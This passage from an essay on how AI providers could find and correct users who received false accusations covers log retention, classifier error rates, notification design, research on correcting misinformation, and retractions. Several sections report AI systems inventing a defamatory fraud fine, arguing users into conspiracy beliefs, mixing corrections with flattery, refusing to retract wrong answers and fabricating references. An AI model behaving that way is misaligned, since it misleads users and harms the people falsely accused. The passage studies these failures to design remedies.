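Deleting everything after 30 days would limit what a leak or a court order could expose. It would also erase the records of most people who need a correction if the complaint comes late. Suppose the assistant has been mentioning the fine for six months when the firm's owner finds out. About 9,000 people have received the claim, but the log covers only the last 1,500, or 17%. Those homeowners are at least the ones most likely to still be choosing a roofer.

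Storing hashes is of limited use for finding the people who received a claim. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one word gives a completely different one. A provider with a hash of each full answer could check whether a complainant's copy was genuine, if the copy was complete and exact. It could not use the hash to find other wordings of the claim, because each wording has its own hash. The 80 different texts about Richard Feynman, for example, would have had 80 different hashes.

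A provider could instead store an embedding of each answer, which is a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. Answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, so the provider could search the embeddings for answers about the fine. But Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. Deleting the chats but keeping the embeddings would therefore protect users much less than it appears to.

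Claim tags would take up less space. Whenever an answer accused someone, software would record the subject, the type of accusation, the date and the account, and the provider could delete the text on its usual schedule. Anthropic's handling of chats that its safety systems flag for breaking the rules is a partial precedent, as it keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

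Nobody knows in advance which accusations are false, so the provider would have to tag them all, creating an index of who had asked about whose alleged crimes. That index could be more dangerous than the chats themselves, because the police or a jealous spouse's lawyer could search it in seconds.

The most promising design adds no new records and restricts searching instead:

1. A reviewer upholds the complaint and writes the claim down as a proposition.
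2. Software picks out conversations that mention the firm during the relevant period.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, marks the answers that contain the claim.
4. A reviewer sees each matching passage without the account name and confirms or rejects it.
5. The system notifies the accounts behind the confirmed passages.

The firm's owner would learn how many notices went out but not who got them. If the claim is about a person, Article 19 of the GDPR might also entitle that person to the recipients' names. Even the count alone would be far better evidence of how many people received the claim than the figure of 2.8 million users in Starbuck's lawsuit. Anthropic already logs each time its staff open a retained business conversation, and reviewers cannot alter the log. A provider could extend that safeguard to searches for a claim.

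The design could also work for business customers whose data the provider doesn't hold. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which activity logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans them for serious misuse and sends any flags to the customer. OpenAI is testing a different arrangement in which its systems would send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Neither company built its system for corrections, but a home-improvement website could scan its own logs for the roofing claim in the same way and notify its users.

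### Finding 1,500 answers among 50,000

Suppose the classifier finds 90% of the month's 1,500 answers that contain the claim and wrongly flags 2% of the other 48,500 answers. Those error rates would be respectable for most purposes. The results are:

- True matches: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350
- False matches: 0.02 × 48,500 = 970
- Total: 2,320, of which 970, or 42%, are false

If the provider notified every match, it would tell 970 people who never received the claim about a fraud fine that they may have received it. Some might already have seen the accusation, for instance in an answer that denied it, but most would first learn of it from the notice, which is meant to protect the firm.

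The rarer the claim, the larger the share of notices that go to people who never received it. If only 50 of the 50,000 answers contained the claim, that share would be 96%. Rarity causes the same problem for the grader that counts probe results.

Classifiers usually give each answer a score, and a provider can reduce false matches by raising the threshold above which an answer counts as a match. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false matches from 2% to 0.2% but also cuts the share of real cases found from 90% to 70%. The provider can also have people check the matches. The table below assumes that these reviewers misjudge 2% of the passages they read.

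| Method | Correct notices | Wrong notices | Wrong share | Recipients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,350 | 970 | 42% | 150 |
| Higher threshold | 1,050 | 97 | 8% | 450 |
| Classifier, then human review | 1,323 | 19 | 1% | 177 |
| Higher threshold, then human review | 1,029 | 2 | 0.2% | 471 |

Human review at the lower threshold looks clearly best here. At 30 seconds a passage, reading 2,320 of them takes about 19 hours, which is a modest amount of work given that a false accusation of fraud reached 1,500 people. The drawback for privacy is that a stranger reads passages from 970 conversations that never contained the claim. Showing reviewers only a few sentences would keep the divorce out of view, although sometimes they will need more context to tell which roofer an answer refers to.

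The higher threshold makes more sense when the claim is about something minor or the provider faces thousands of complaints at once. It also suits people who would rather leave some recipients of a claim about them uncorrected than have even one neighbour hear the rumour for the first time.

All these figures start from the 50,000 conversations that mention the firm. If the first step misses conversations that misspell the firm's name, or answers that say only "the company you asked about", they never reach the classifier. The provider can check for this by comparing the number of matches with the number it estimated from its probes. If it expected 1,500 and found 400, either the search or the estimate is wrong, and it should find out which before telling the firm's owner that the job is done.

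### How well other notices work

Carmakers recalling vehicles in the United States generally have to write to owners within 60 days of reporting a defect to the safety regulator. They get the addresses from state registration records, and owners typically bring in about two-thirds or more of the recalled cars. Makers of toasters and toys usually have no such list. At a workshop in 2017, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the correction rate for recalled products already in consumers' hands at about 6%.

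Some of that gap exists because people take faulty brakes more seriously than faulty toasters, and may have thrown out a cheap toaster years ago. But knowing whom to write to must also matter a great deal. An AI provider can contact its signed-in users, as a carmaker can contact car owners, but like a toaster maker it doesn't know how to reach everyone else.

A correction duty could borrow its notification threshold from data breach law. Under Article 34 of the GDPR, a company must tell people about a breach of their personal data if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, the company must make a public announcement or do something equally effective. A correction duty should not automatically copy the public announcement rule, because in a case like the roofing firm's, an announcement would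 often do more harm than no announcement.

People's responses to data breaches are not encouraging. *(How) Do People Change Their Passwords After a Breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used browsing and password data from 249 people, 63 of whom had accounts on websites that had announced breaches. Only 21 of the 63 changed their passwords on those sites, and only 8 did so within three months, though some of the 63 may never have received a notice. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton, Lavery and Romanosky, 2016) had a more encouraging result. In its survey of American adults, 62% of those who remembered a recent notice had accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. That figure is probably too high, because people who ignored a notice are less likely to remember it.

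A notice about a roofer asks for less than either of these, since the homeowner only has to read it. Social networks have sent notices of this kind:

- In early 2018, Twitter notified about 1.4 million people in the United States who had followed or interacted with accounts linked to a Russian propaganda operation.
- In April 2020, Facebook began showing messages to people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful false posts about COVID-19 that it had since removed. The first version sent them to a page of debunked myths without identifying the post. A later version told them which post it was.
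- X alerts people when a post they have liked, replied to or reposted later receives a Community Note, a correction written and rated by users.

These notices are the closest comparison, but the networks do not seem to have published how many people opened them. The networks also relied on likes and replies, so they missed everyone who read a false post without reacting. An AI provider can also find users who did not react, because its log links each stored answer to a conversation.

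Even a decent effort may reach only a minority of recipients. Suppose that 300 of the 1,500 recipients had no account, used a temporary chat or have deleted the conversation. Of the remaining 1,200, the search and human review find 88%, or about 1,060. If 40% of those open the notice, about 420 people read it, or 28% of all recipients. The 40% is a guess, but regulators should not expect a notice to reach nearly everyone, and providers should not be excused from the duty to notify because they can't reach them all.

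### Deciding whether to send a notice

Most errors don't warrant a notice. If the assistant says that the firm opened in 2009 when it opened in 2011, sending 1,500 alerts would annoy the recipients and teach them to ignore the next one. A notice is warranted when the assistant falsely accuses a person or firm of crime, dishonesty or dangerous work, or falsely says that a business has closed or a person has died.

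The second consideration is whether the recipient was likely to act on the claim. A homeowner who asked "Should I sign with this firm?" was likely to, while someone who asked for a list of 20 roofers and got the fine in a footnote probably wasn't. There may be more evidence in the log, such as the user asking the assistant to draft a cancellation email straight afterwards, or replying that the claim sounded wrong. But judging each person's intentions this way would mean reading much more of the conversation, so sorting by the question that produced the claim seems a reasonable compromise.

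How quickly a notice loses its value depends on the decision at stake. Most homeowners will have picked a roofer within a few weeks, so a notice sent a year later will rarely win a falsely accused firm any work, although some people will need another roof or have passed the story to a neighbour. A false claim that a man murdered his children, like the one about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, does not become harmless in the same way. The provider should notify people about commercial accusations only if it can do so quickly, but should notify them about grave personal accusations even years later.

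Certainty matters because a misdirected notice does harm. If a correct notice does an amount of good G and a wrong one does an amount of harm H, a match with probability p of being correct is worth a notice when:

p × G > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (G + H)

If a wrong notice does as much harm as a correct one does good, p has to exceed 50% for the notices to be worth sending. With the classifier alone, p averages 58%, which is only just enough. If a wrong notice does three times as much harm, which is possible for a firm that few people have heard anything bad about, p has to exceed 75%. Human review raises p to nearly 99%, well above both thresholds.

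The subject of a false claim should normally be able to veto notifying the people who received it, as with a public notice. There are two exceptions. If the claim flatters the subject, for example by saying that an uninsured roofer has insurance, a veto would protect the roofer rather than the people who were misled. And a homeowner who lost a deposit by cancelling a contract because of a false claim has her own interest in learning that it was false, though it seems harsh to let that override the wishes of somebody falsely accused of a serious crime.

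For the invented fine, these considerations favour notifying people who asked about the firm by name in the past two or three months, after human review and with the owner's consent. People who received the claim in a long list could get a less prominent note, left in the conversation.

### Where the notice should appear

The natural place for a correction is the original conversation, in keeping with the press rule that an error should be corrected on the same platform. A note there also reaches people who return to an old chat to copy something into an email.

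Few people reopen a chat about a roofer, however, so the note needs an alert. A banner inside the app is safer than an email or a lock-screen message, which others in the household might read. The provider should use the alert only to say that it has corrected an earlier answer, and leave the details in the conversation. Privacy matters more for a question about a neighbour's criminal record than for one about gutters, but the provider can't easily tell which users need it.

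A note in the conversation cannot reach some recipients. According to OpenAI, users cannot reopen an unsaved temporary chat from their history once they leave it. If the company still had a copy of the chat and could link it to an account, it could show a general alert in that account. But people choose temporary chats to avoid leaving a trace, and a message about one a fortnight later would alarm them. It would be better not to contact these users unless the claim puts someone in danger.

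The other option is to wait for a related question. When a homeowner next asks about roofers, the assistant could begin by explaining that it has no basis for the fine it mentioned earlier. She then gets the correction while she is thinking about the subject and may still have a choice to make. She never gets it if she has stopped asking because she believed the claim and hired somebody else. The provider also has to keep a small claim tag recording that she received the claim, though only for confirmed recipients and only until they have been notified.

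The two methods work well together. The provider could put a note in the conversation with a discreet alert, and if the user hasn't opened it after a week, the assistant could mention the correction the next time she asks about roofing work. The provider should delete the tag once she has seen the correction in either place, or after a few months. Shared accounts remain a problem, since the person who sees the correction may not be the one who read the claim.

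## Writing a correction that changes what people believe

A homeowner who opens the notice about the roofing firm may accept that the firm was never fined and still hire somebody else. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from a claim after they have accepted that it is false. The effect limits what any notice can achieve, but research on it gives some guidance on wording.

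### The warehouse fire

The standard demonstration comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), though a longer paper in 1994 made it famous. They gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, the students read that a short circuit had occurred near a closet that held oil paint and gas cylinders. For some students, the eleventh message was a correction stating that the closet had been empty.

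The students wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered questions about the facts and questions that required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Students who had read the correction referred to the paint and gas 3.4 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for students who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, even though 80% of the corrected students remembered the correction.

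A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether supplying another cause helps. One group learned that the closet was empty and that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What the students read | Inferences about paint and gas | Inferences about arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| The same, then a message that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 |
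| The same correction, plus evidence of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Evidence of arson only, with no mention of paint and gas | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone had almost no effect, but the denial with a replacement reduced the inferences nearly to the level found among students who had never heard of the paint. However, students given the replacement still mentioned the paint or gas directly about as often as the others who had read about them.

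The benefit of a replacement is less certain than its reputation suggests. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reran the 1994 version online with 78 people. This time the bare denial reduced references to the paint and gas, and the data were inconclusive about whether adding arson helped further. The groups were small, so the experiment doesn't refute the original finding.

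### A gap in the story or a failure of memory

Johnson and Seifert think people keep using the false claim because the correction leaves a gap in the story. The fire had toxic fumes and explosions, and without the gas cylinders nothing explains them. People apparently prefer a complete story with a discredited part to an incomplete one.

The main alternative explanation is that people fail to retrieve the correction when they need it. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* summarises an account in which memory stores the claim and the correction together, and a related question activates information whether or not it is correct. A question about explosions easily brings the gas cylinders to mind, but remembering that someone withdrew the claim about them takes more effort.

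Johnson and Seifert tested whether merely having the materials in mind was enough to prompt inferences about them. A third group in the first experiment read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this, but they made an average of only 1.1 inferences about such materials. This favours the gap explanation, but the other could easily be true as well, because someone who recalls a correction when asked may not have thought of it while explaining the explosions.

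If the problem is a gap, a notice should offer another explanation for whatever the false claim explained, but if the problem is retrieval, it should tie the correction closely to the claim so that people who remember one also remember the other. For the roofing firm, the gap may be small, since a homeowner who asked only whether the firm was any good wasn't using the fine to explain anything. But if she had wondered why its quote was so low, the fine would have given her a reason, and a notice that only denied the fine would leave her without one.

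### How much corrections achieve

Meta-analyses that pool many of these experiments mostly report d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If a correction has a d of 0.39, about 65% of the people who read it believe the claim less than the average person who didn't.

*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Corrections had large effects (d = 1.14 to 1.33), but much of the false belief remained afterwards (d = 0.75 to 1.06). *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020), which pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants, also found some remaining influence, but far less. The correlation was 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.1.

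A third meta-analysis, by Chan and Albarracín (2023), seemed to show that corrections of scientific misinformation don't work, with an average d of 0.11 that was not statistically significant. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to pooling how far corrections reduced belief with how much belief remained, the second counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

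Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling in a published reply. Their paper was mainly about what makes corrections work better or worse, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. But they agree that corrections have an effect, and put it at 0.39 when measured separately. Simmons gets 0.48 from the same data and advises against citing either number, because the underlying studies are too different to average. That caution applies to all of these figures. They support the conclusion that corrections usually help but usually leave some of the false belief in place, and they don't support a much more precise one.

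The most relevant meta-analysis for the roofing firm may be *Countering Corporate Misinformation*, which covers organisations' responses to false claims. Across 13 studies with 5,650 participants, the responses reduced belief in the claims (d = 0.24). This modest effect is one reason for the owner to want the notice to come from the provider.

### Whether a correction can backfire

Providers might worry that a correction will strengthen the false belief. This idea became popular after *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported an experiment in which 130 students read a mock news article about President Bush defending the Iraq war. Some versions added a correction saying that investigators had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservative students, 32% agreed that Iraq had had such weapons without the correction, and 64% agreed with it. Among the other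 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it.

Only 33 conservatives took part, divided between the two versions. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version of the experiment a few months later, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. They suggested several reasons for the different result, including simpler wording and a change in what Republican politicians were saying, but could not tell which was right.

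Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale, running five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised topics on which backfire seemed most likely, and found that none of the corrections backfired.

Nyhan has since accepted that the backfire effect is "extremely rare in practice". Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, also complains that journalists exaggerated the original result, which had appeared in only some of the experiments. So fear of backfire is a poor reason to withhold a notice from somebody who received the claim. Backfire is even less likely when the claim is that a roofer committed fraud, because few people's identity depends on believing it. Telling people who never heard the accusation is a real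 but separate danger.

### How long a correction lasts

The worry that corrections fade has better support. According to Nyhan, their effects sometimes last for weeks but often wear off. In April 2011, President Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the United States rose at once but had returned to its earlier level by 2012.

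Politicians and commentators kept repeating that claim, however, which they would not do with an accusation against a roofer. The assistant itself is most likely to repeat the accusation, so a provider should stop it from doing so before sending correction notices. Otherwise, a homeowner who reads a correction on Monday and gets the accusation again on Thursday will reasonably wonder which to believe.

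Nyhan thinks corrections also fail because they don't reach the right people. Fact-checkers examined some articles on untrustworthy websites, but only 3% of the Americans who read one of those articles before the 2016 election also read the fact-check. A notice in the conversation where the claim appeared should do far better, even if most recipients never open it.

### When the belief goes but the dislike stays

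In experiments published in 2016 as *Belief Echoes*, the political scientist Emily Thorson gave participants a damaging false claim about a politician, followed immediately by a correction. They accepted the correction but still thought worse of the politician than people who had never read the claim. This form of continued influence matters particularly to people who have been defamed.

One explanation is that readers draw conclusions about character from the claim, and the correction doesn't address those conclusions. The dissertation *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* found that corrections reduced belief in a false claim more than they reduced the negative attitude it had produced, and that the traits people inferred about the subject were harder to dislodge than the facts. A homeowner might accept that there was no fine but still feel that the firm is a bit shady, and she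 may not remember where the feeling came from.

Corrections may work as well against negative claims as against positive ones. In an experiment reported in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of positive and negative messages equally, but the negative messages had changed attitudes more, so a larger effect remained after correction.

A successful correction therefore does not fully compensate a defamed subject. A homeowner with three similar quotes needs only slight unease about one firm to pick another, so even a very small remaining effect could lose the roofer the job. Courts should also be cautious about treating a correction as proof that the harm has ended. Under the Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a lingering injury to someone's reputation would go uncompensated after a proper correction unless it caused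 provable economic loss.

### When the AI system issues the correction

Most of this research used news stories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recover from false claims an AI model made to them in conversation, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

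The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and the model rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief also rose, by about 12 points, and then fell by 15.4 after the correction. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%.

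This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can undo a belief it created. The result seems to conflict with the warehouse experiments, probably partly because the correction was a whole conversation aimed at what each person had heard. The type of question also matters. Costello and colleagues asked people directly how far they believed the theory, and Johnson and Seifert's students also did well on direct questions. In the first experiment, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas when asked what was responsible for the fire, although nearly two-thirds mentioned them somewhere in their answers. A homeowner choosing a roofer is doing something closer to answering the indirect questions.

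The correction also came immediately, and the participants had started out undecided about a well-known theory. Most homeowners have no opinion of a small roofer before they ask an AI system about it, so a correction can hardly leave them less suspicious of the firm than they were at the start.

Encouragingly, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. The homeowners who most readily believed the assistant about the fine may therefore be the most willing to believe its correction.

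However, the provider should not leave the wording of the correction to the model. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond, in five languages, to requests that contain a factual error. In one example, a student wanted search terms for an exam topic. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers, but 29.4% of all answers mixed pushback with praise or confirmation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that figure was 60.1%. Most models tended to affirm first. The answers averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

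The researchers then showed some of these answers to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated each false statement before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Softer wording, such as calling a statement an oversimplification, did not. Among Chinese speakers, only answers that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect, and the researchers don't explain this pattern. Even after an explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 47% of the time, and German speakers only 44%.

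These were difficult academic statements, and the participants were looking for search terms, so a short notice about a roofer should do better. But the study shows what could go wrong if the assistant raises the correction when the homeowner next asks about roofing. It might put the correction near the end of a long answer about slate and say only that earlier concerns about one firm may have been overstated. The provider should write the correction in advance and display it as a separate block above the answer.

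The provider also cannot count on the assistant to withdraw the claim when a suspicious user challenges it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models tended to retract answers that their internal signals marked as false and to stand by those marked as true, even wrong ones. Altering the signals to mark an answer as false made retractions much more common. So a model that learned the false claim about the fine in training may confirm it, as ChatGPT did with the academic's research project in the Canadian regulators' test.

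### Whether warning labels would do the job

Providers already put general warnings on their products, and the Georgia court gave weight to those warnings in Walters' case. But they give people little protection against a particular false claim. Connor Desai and Reimers cite earlier experiments in which researchers warned people beforehand that misinformation tends to persist, and the misinformation still influenced their reasoning. A label under every answer also can't help a homeowner tell the invented fine from the firm's correct phone number.

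Warnings inside an answer seem more useful. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. More impersonal phrases had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. But such warnings work only if the system hedges where it is likely to be wrong, and a model that confidently invents a court case would give no warning. Labels may reduce how many homeowners believe the next false claim, but they do little for those who already believe this one.

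### Two notices about the fine

Here is a notice that a cautious legal department might approve:

> We're always working to improve your experience. Some information in a previous response about a local business may have been incomplete or out of date. Please remember to verify important information.

And here is a better one:

> **Correction to an answer you received on 3 March**
>
> This assistant told you that a court had fined Summit Roofing for fraud. That is false. We searched court records and news reports and found no such fine. The assistant had no source for the claim and made it up. The claim is no reason to think less of the firm, and if it affected your choice of roofer, you may want to look at the firm again.

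The experiments support some of the differences more strongly than others. Most of the experiments corrected a claim within minutes, concerned strangers or politics, and had everyone in the group read the same text. None of those discussed here tested a notice about a private AI answer that someone had read weeks earlier.

The better notice repeats the accusation. Experiments that Connor Desai and Reimers cite found that corrections work better when they explicitly repeat the false claim, although older advice was to avoid this for fear of making the claim more familiar. Repetition probably helps even more after three weeks, because a homeowner who has forgotten the details may still doubt the firm but can't connect "some information" with the fine. Repeating the accusation also does more harm if the notice goes to the wrong user, which is another reason for a person to check the matches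 first.

It then says "That is false", which fits the finding on explicit refutation. A provider that knows only that it can't support the claim could write "The assistant had no basis for saying this, and you should disregard it", which is just as direct and still accurate. "May have been incomplete" is worse than either, because it suggests that there is more to know about the claim.

The order of the sentences matters less, despite the popular rule of stating the truth before the falsehood. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) state their conclusion in their title, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. For an old answer, it seems sensible to begin with the claim so that the reader knows what the notice is about. Leading with the truth would also be odd when the truth is only that something did not happen, as in "No court fined this roofer."

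An alternative explanation is hard to supply when the assistant invented everything. In the warehouse example, arson explained the fire. The sentence saying that the assistant made the claim up explains only the error, and *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* found no evidence that this kind of explanation makes a correction work better. It is still worth one sentence, because otherwise a homeowner may suppose that the assistant had read about a real scandal. If the assistant had instead confused two firms, the notice could give a true alternative, that a court fined a different roofer. It could leave out that firm's name unless the reader needs it to avoid a second mix-up.

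Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from whoever spread the false claim, which gives a notice from the AI provider an advantage. A provider admitting its own error has no obvious motive to lie, whereas a roofer denying fraud does. The provider should therefore present the correction as its own and not pass on the owner's denial, although the notice could link to a statement from the firm.

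The request not to count the claim against the firm is meant to reduce the lingering attitude. Whether it will is a guess, since the research shows that inferences about character persist but not that a sentence like this removes them. The provider checked only one accusation, so it should not go further and call the firm honest, which would be a new, unchecked claim. Suggesting that the homeowner look at the firm again is safer and may do more good, because she can then replace a vague impression with reviews and references.

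Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective after a delay, or when people have met the claim several times. Once a complaint arrives, a provider can avoid adding two more weeks of delay while lawyers polish the notice. It could also make the notice's effect last longer by reminding the homeowner once, ideally in the same words, when she next asks about roofers. More reminders would probably annoy her, and each would mention fraud again.

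Providers could replace some of this guesswork with evidence by sending recipients one of two wordings at random and asking a week later whether they would consider hiring the firm. That question should capture lingering doubts better than asking whether they believe the firm was fined. One complaint would rarely provide enough answers. If 420 people read the notice and half of them responded, each wording would have 105 answers, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.39 in d, which is as large as the whole effect of correction in Chan and Albarracin's data. Pooling ten similar complaints would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.12, small enough to test whether a sentence such as "Please don't count the claim against the firm" helps.

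## Keeping a public record and reaching later copies

By the time a homeowner reads the notice about the roofing firm, she may have pasted the claim into an email to her neighbours, and a notice in her account won't reach that copy. A public record might help people who come across such copies. Scientific publishing has had one for decades, in which journals retract papers and tell readers to stop relying on them. Retracted papers still circulate, even though conditions for correcting them are nearly ideal, since the text is fixed, the notice is public and databases list who cites the paper.

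### Citations after a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing any of 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They found 13,252 such sentences in articles published after the year of the retraction, of which only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction.

More than one researcher in twenty may know about a retraction, because those who know will mostly leave the paper out and so aren't counted. An article may also mention the retraction once and cite the paper in five other sentences. But someone who comes across a retracted paper in another article will rarely learn there that the journal withdrew it.

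Hsiao and Schneider also summarise a case study of a 2005 clinical trial report, which claimed that a diet rich in omega-3 fats helped people with a chronic lung disease. The journal retracted the report in 2008 because an author had falsified data. Researchers read 112 later works that cited the trial, and 5 (4.5%) mentioned the retraction. They then took 35 recent works that described the trial's methods or results without mentioning the retraction, and examined publications that cited those works. Of 161 such citations, 23 seemed to rely on the false results without citing the trial itself, so a search for works that cited the trial would have missed them.

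Publicity helps a correction reach later mentions of a false claim. Among citations of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, the share that mentioned its retraction rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018. A false claim that a roofing company was fined will never get that much publicity, and the company's owner wouldn't want it to.

It is less clear how much a retraction reduces citations. Hsiao and Schneider mention a study in which citations fell for 240 of 250 retracted articles, but citations tend to fall as papers age anyway. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a preprint on 172 clinical trial papers by a single author, 102 of which carried a retraction or another editorial notice. Citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly, whether or not a paper had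 a notice. The notices came five years after publication on average, by which time other work had already incorporated the results. Only 23 of the notices were retractions, and one author's papers may not be typical, but the delay alone would explain much of the similarity.

### Why readers miss the notice

Some researchers cite a copy they saved before the retraction. Others copy a reference from another article without opening the paper. Even those who look up the paper may not see the retraction notice. When the researchers behind the omega-3 case study searched 12 platforms for the trial's title in 2020, the notice appeared above the paper on only four. Google Scholar didn't show the notice in a default search, and ScienceDirect, the publisher's platform, listed it 82nd.

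NISO, an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, has tried to fix this. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) asks publishers to:

- put "RETRACTED:" in front of the paper's title and a watermark on the PDF
- link the paper and the notice in both directions, and make the notice free to read
- send machine-readable data about the retraction to the databases and archives that received the paper
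- consider telling others who may hold a copy, such as preprint servers

The colon after "RETRACTED" helps distinguish a withdrawn paper from one that merely uses the word in its title. The practice is voluntary, and NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not know where all the copies are. A publisher also cannot add a watermark to a PDF that someone has already downloaded.

### Whether AI systems notice retractions

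AI systems miss these notices too. In a 2025 study, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to assess the quality of each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had attracted serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The researchers deliberately did not ask about retraction, because ordinary users wouldn't.

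Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted doesn't help much if the model can't search the web. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 high-profile papers, all retracted before October 2023. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 16%, and DeepSeek R1 recognised 12%. Only about 0.1% of the models' usable answers about sound papers wrongly said the paper had been retracted.

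Another test produced many more false alarms. Researchers gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked them to identify the retracted papers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of the sound papers by an author with many retractions, and about 4.5% of papers by other people with the same surname and initial. The chatbots may have relied partly on authors' names, which is roughly what happened to Ashley MacIsaac.

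Consumer products did somewhat better in mid-2025. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, starting with a general question about the topic and ending with why the journal had retracted the paper. ChatGPT 5 answered all five correctly for 8 of the papers, Claude for 7 and Microsoft Copilot for 4. Three tools made for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none, perhaps because they relied on infrequently updated databases. Fifteen papers is a small sample, and providers have since replaced many of these models.

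Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote 93 questions, each based on the conclusion of a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and recognised the retraction in 46. Grok 3 drew on them in 69 and recognised the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper but made up references in 82 answers.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems by 1 − U/C, where C is the number of citations a system uses to support its claims and U is how many of those are retracted papers cited without a warning. As the proposal notes, a system that cites broadly may score about 0.998 simply because retractions are rare. Dividing U by the number of retracted papers the system used, instead of C, would be more informative. By that measure, ChatGPT-4o recognised about 62% of the retractions in the stem-cell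 test (46 of 74) and Grok 3 about 46%.

The most encouraging evidence comes from an MIT Technology Review report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The magazine tested research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. One tool, Consensus, cited 18 of the papers without mentioning the retractions. After its developers added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, it cited five.

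Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, offers a likely reason why that worked. A public collection of scientific papers used to train models contained about 12,200 retracted papers, 79% of which had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. In a collection of EU law, 95.5% of the officially corrected errors that Gracia could test were still in their original form.

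Gracia then showed five models the wrong and corrected versions of 59 legal passages side by side and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The labels made the task easy and were in the question itself, so the experiment doesn't show what effect labels in training data would have. But it suggests that a correction should include a label that software can read, since better wording alone may not be enough.

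### Where copies of an AI claim go

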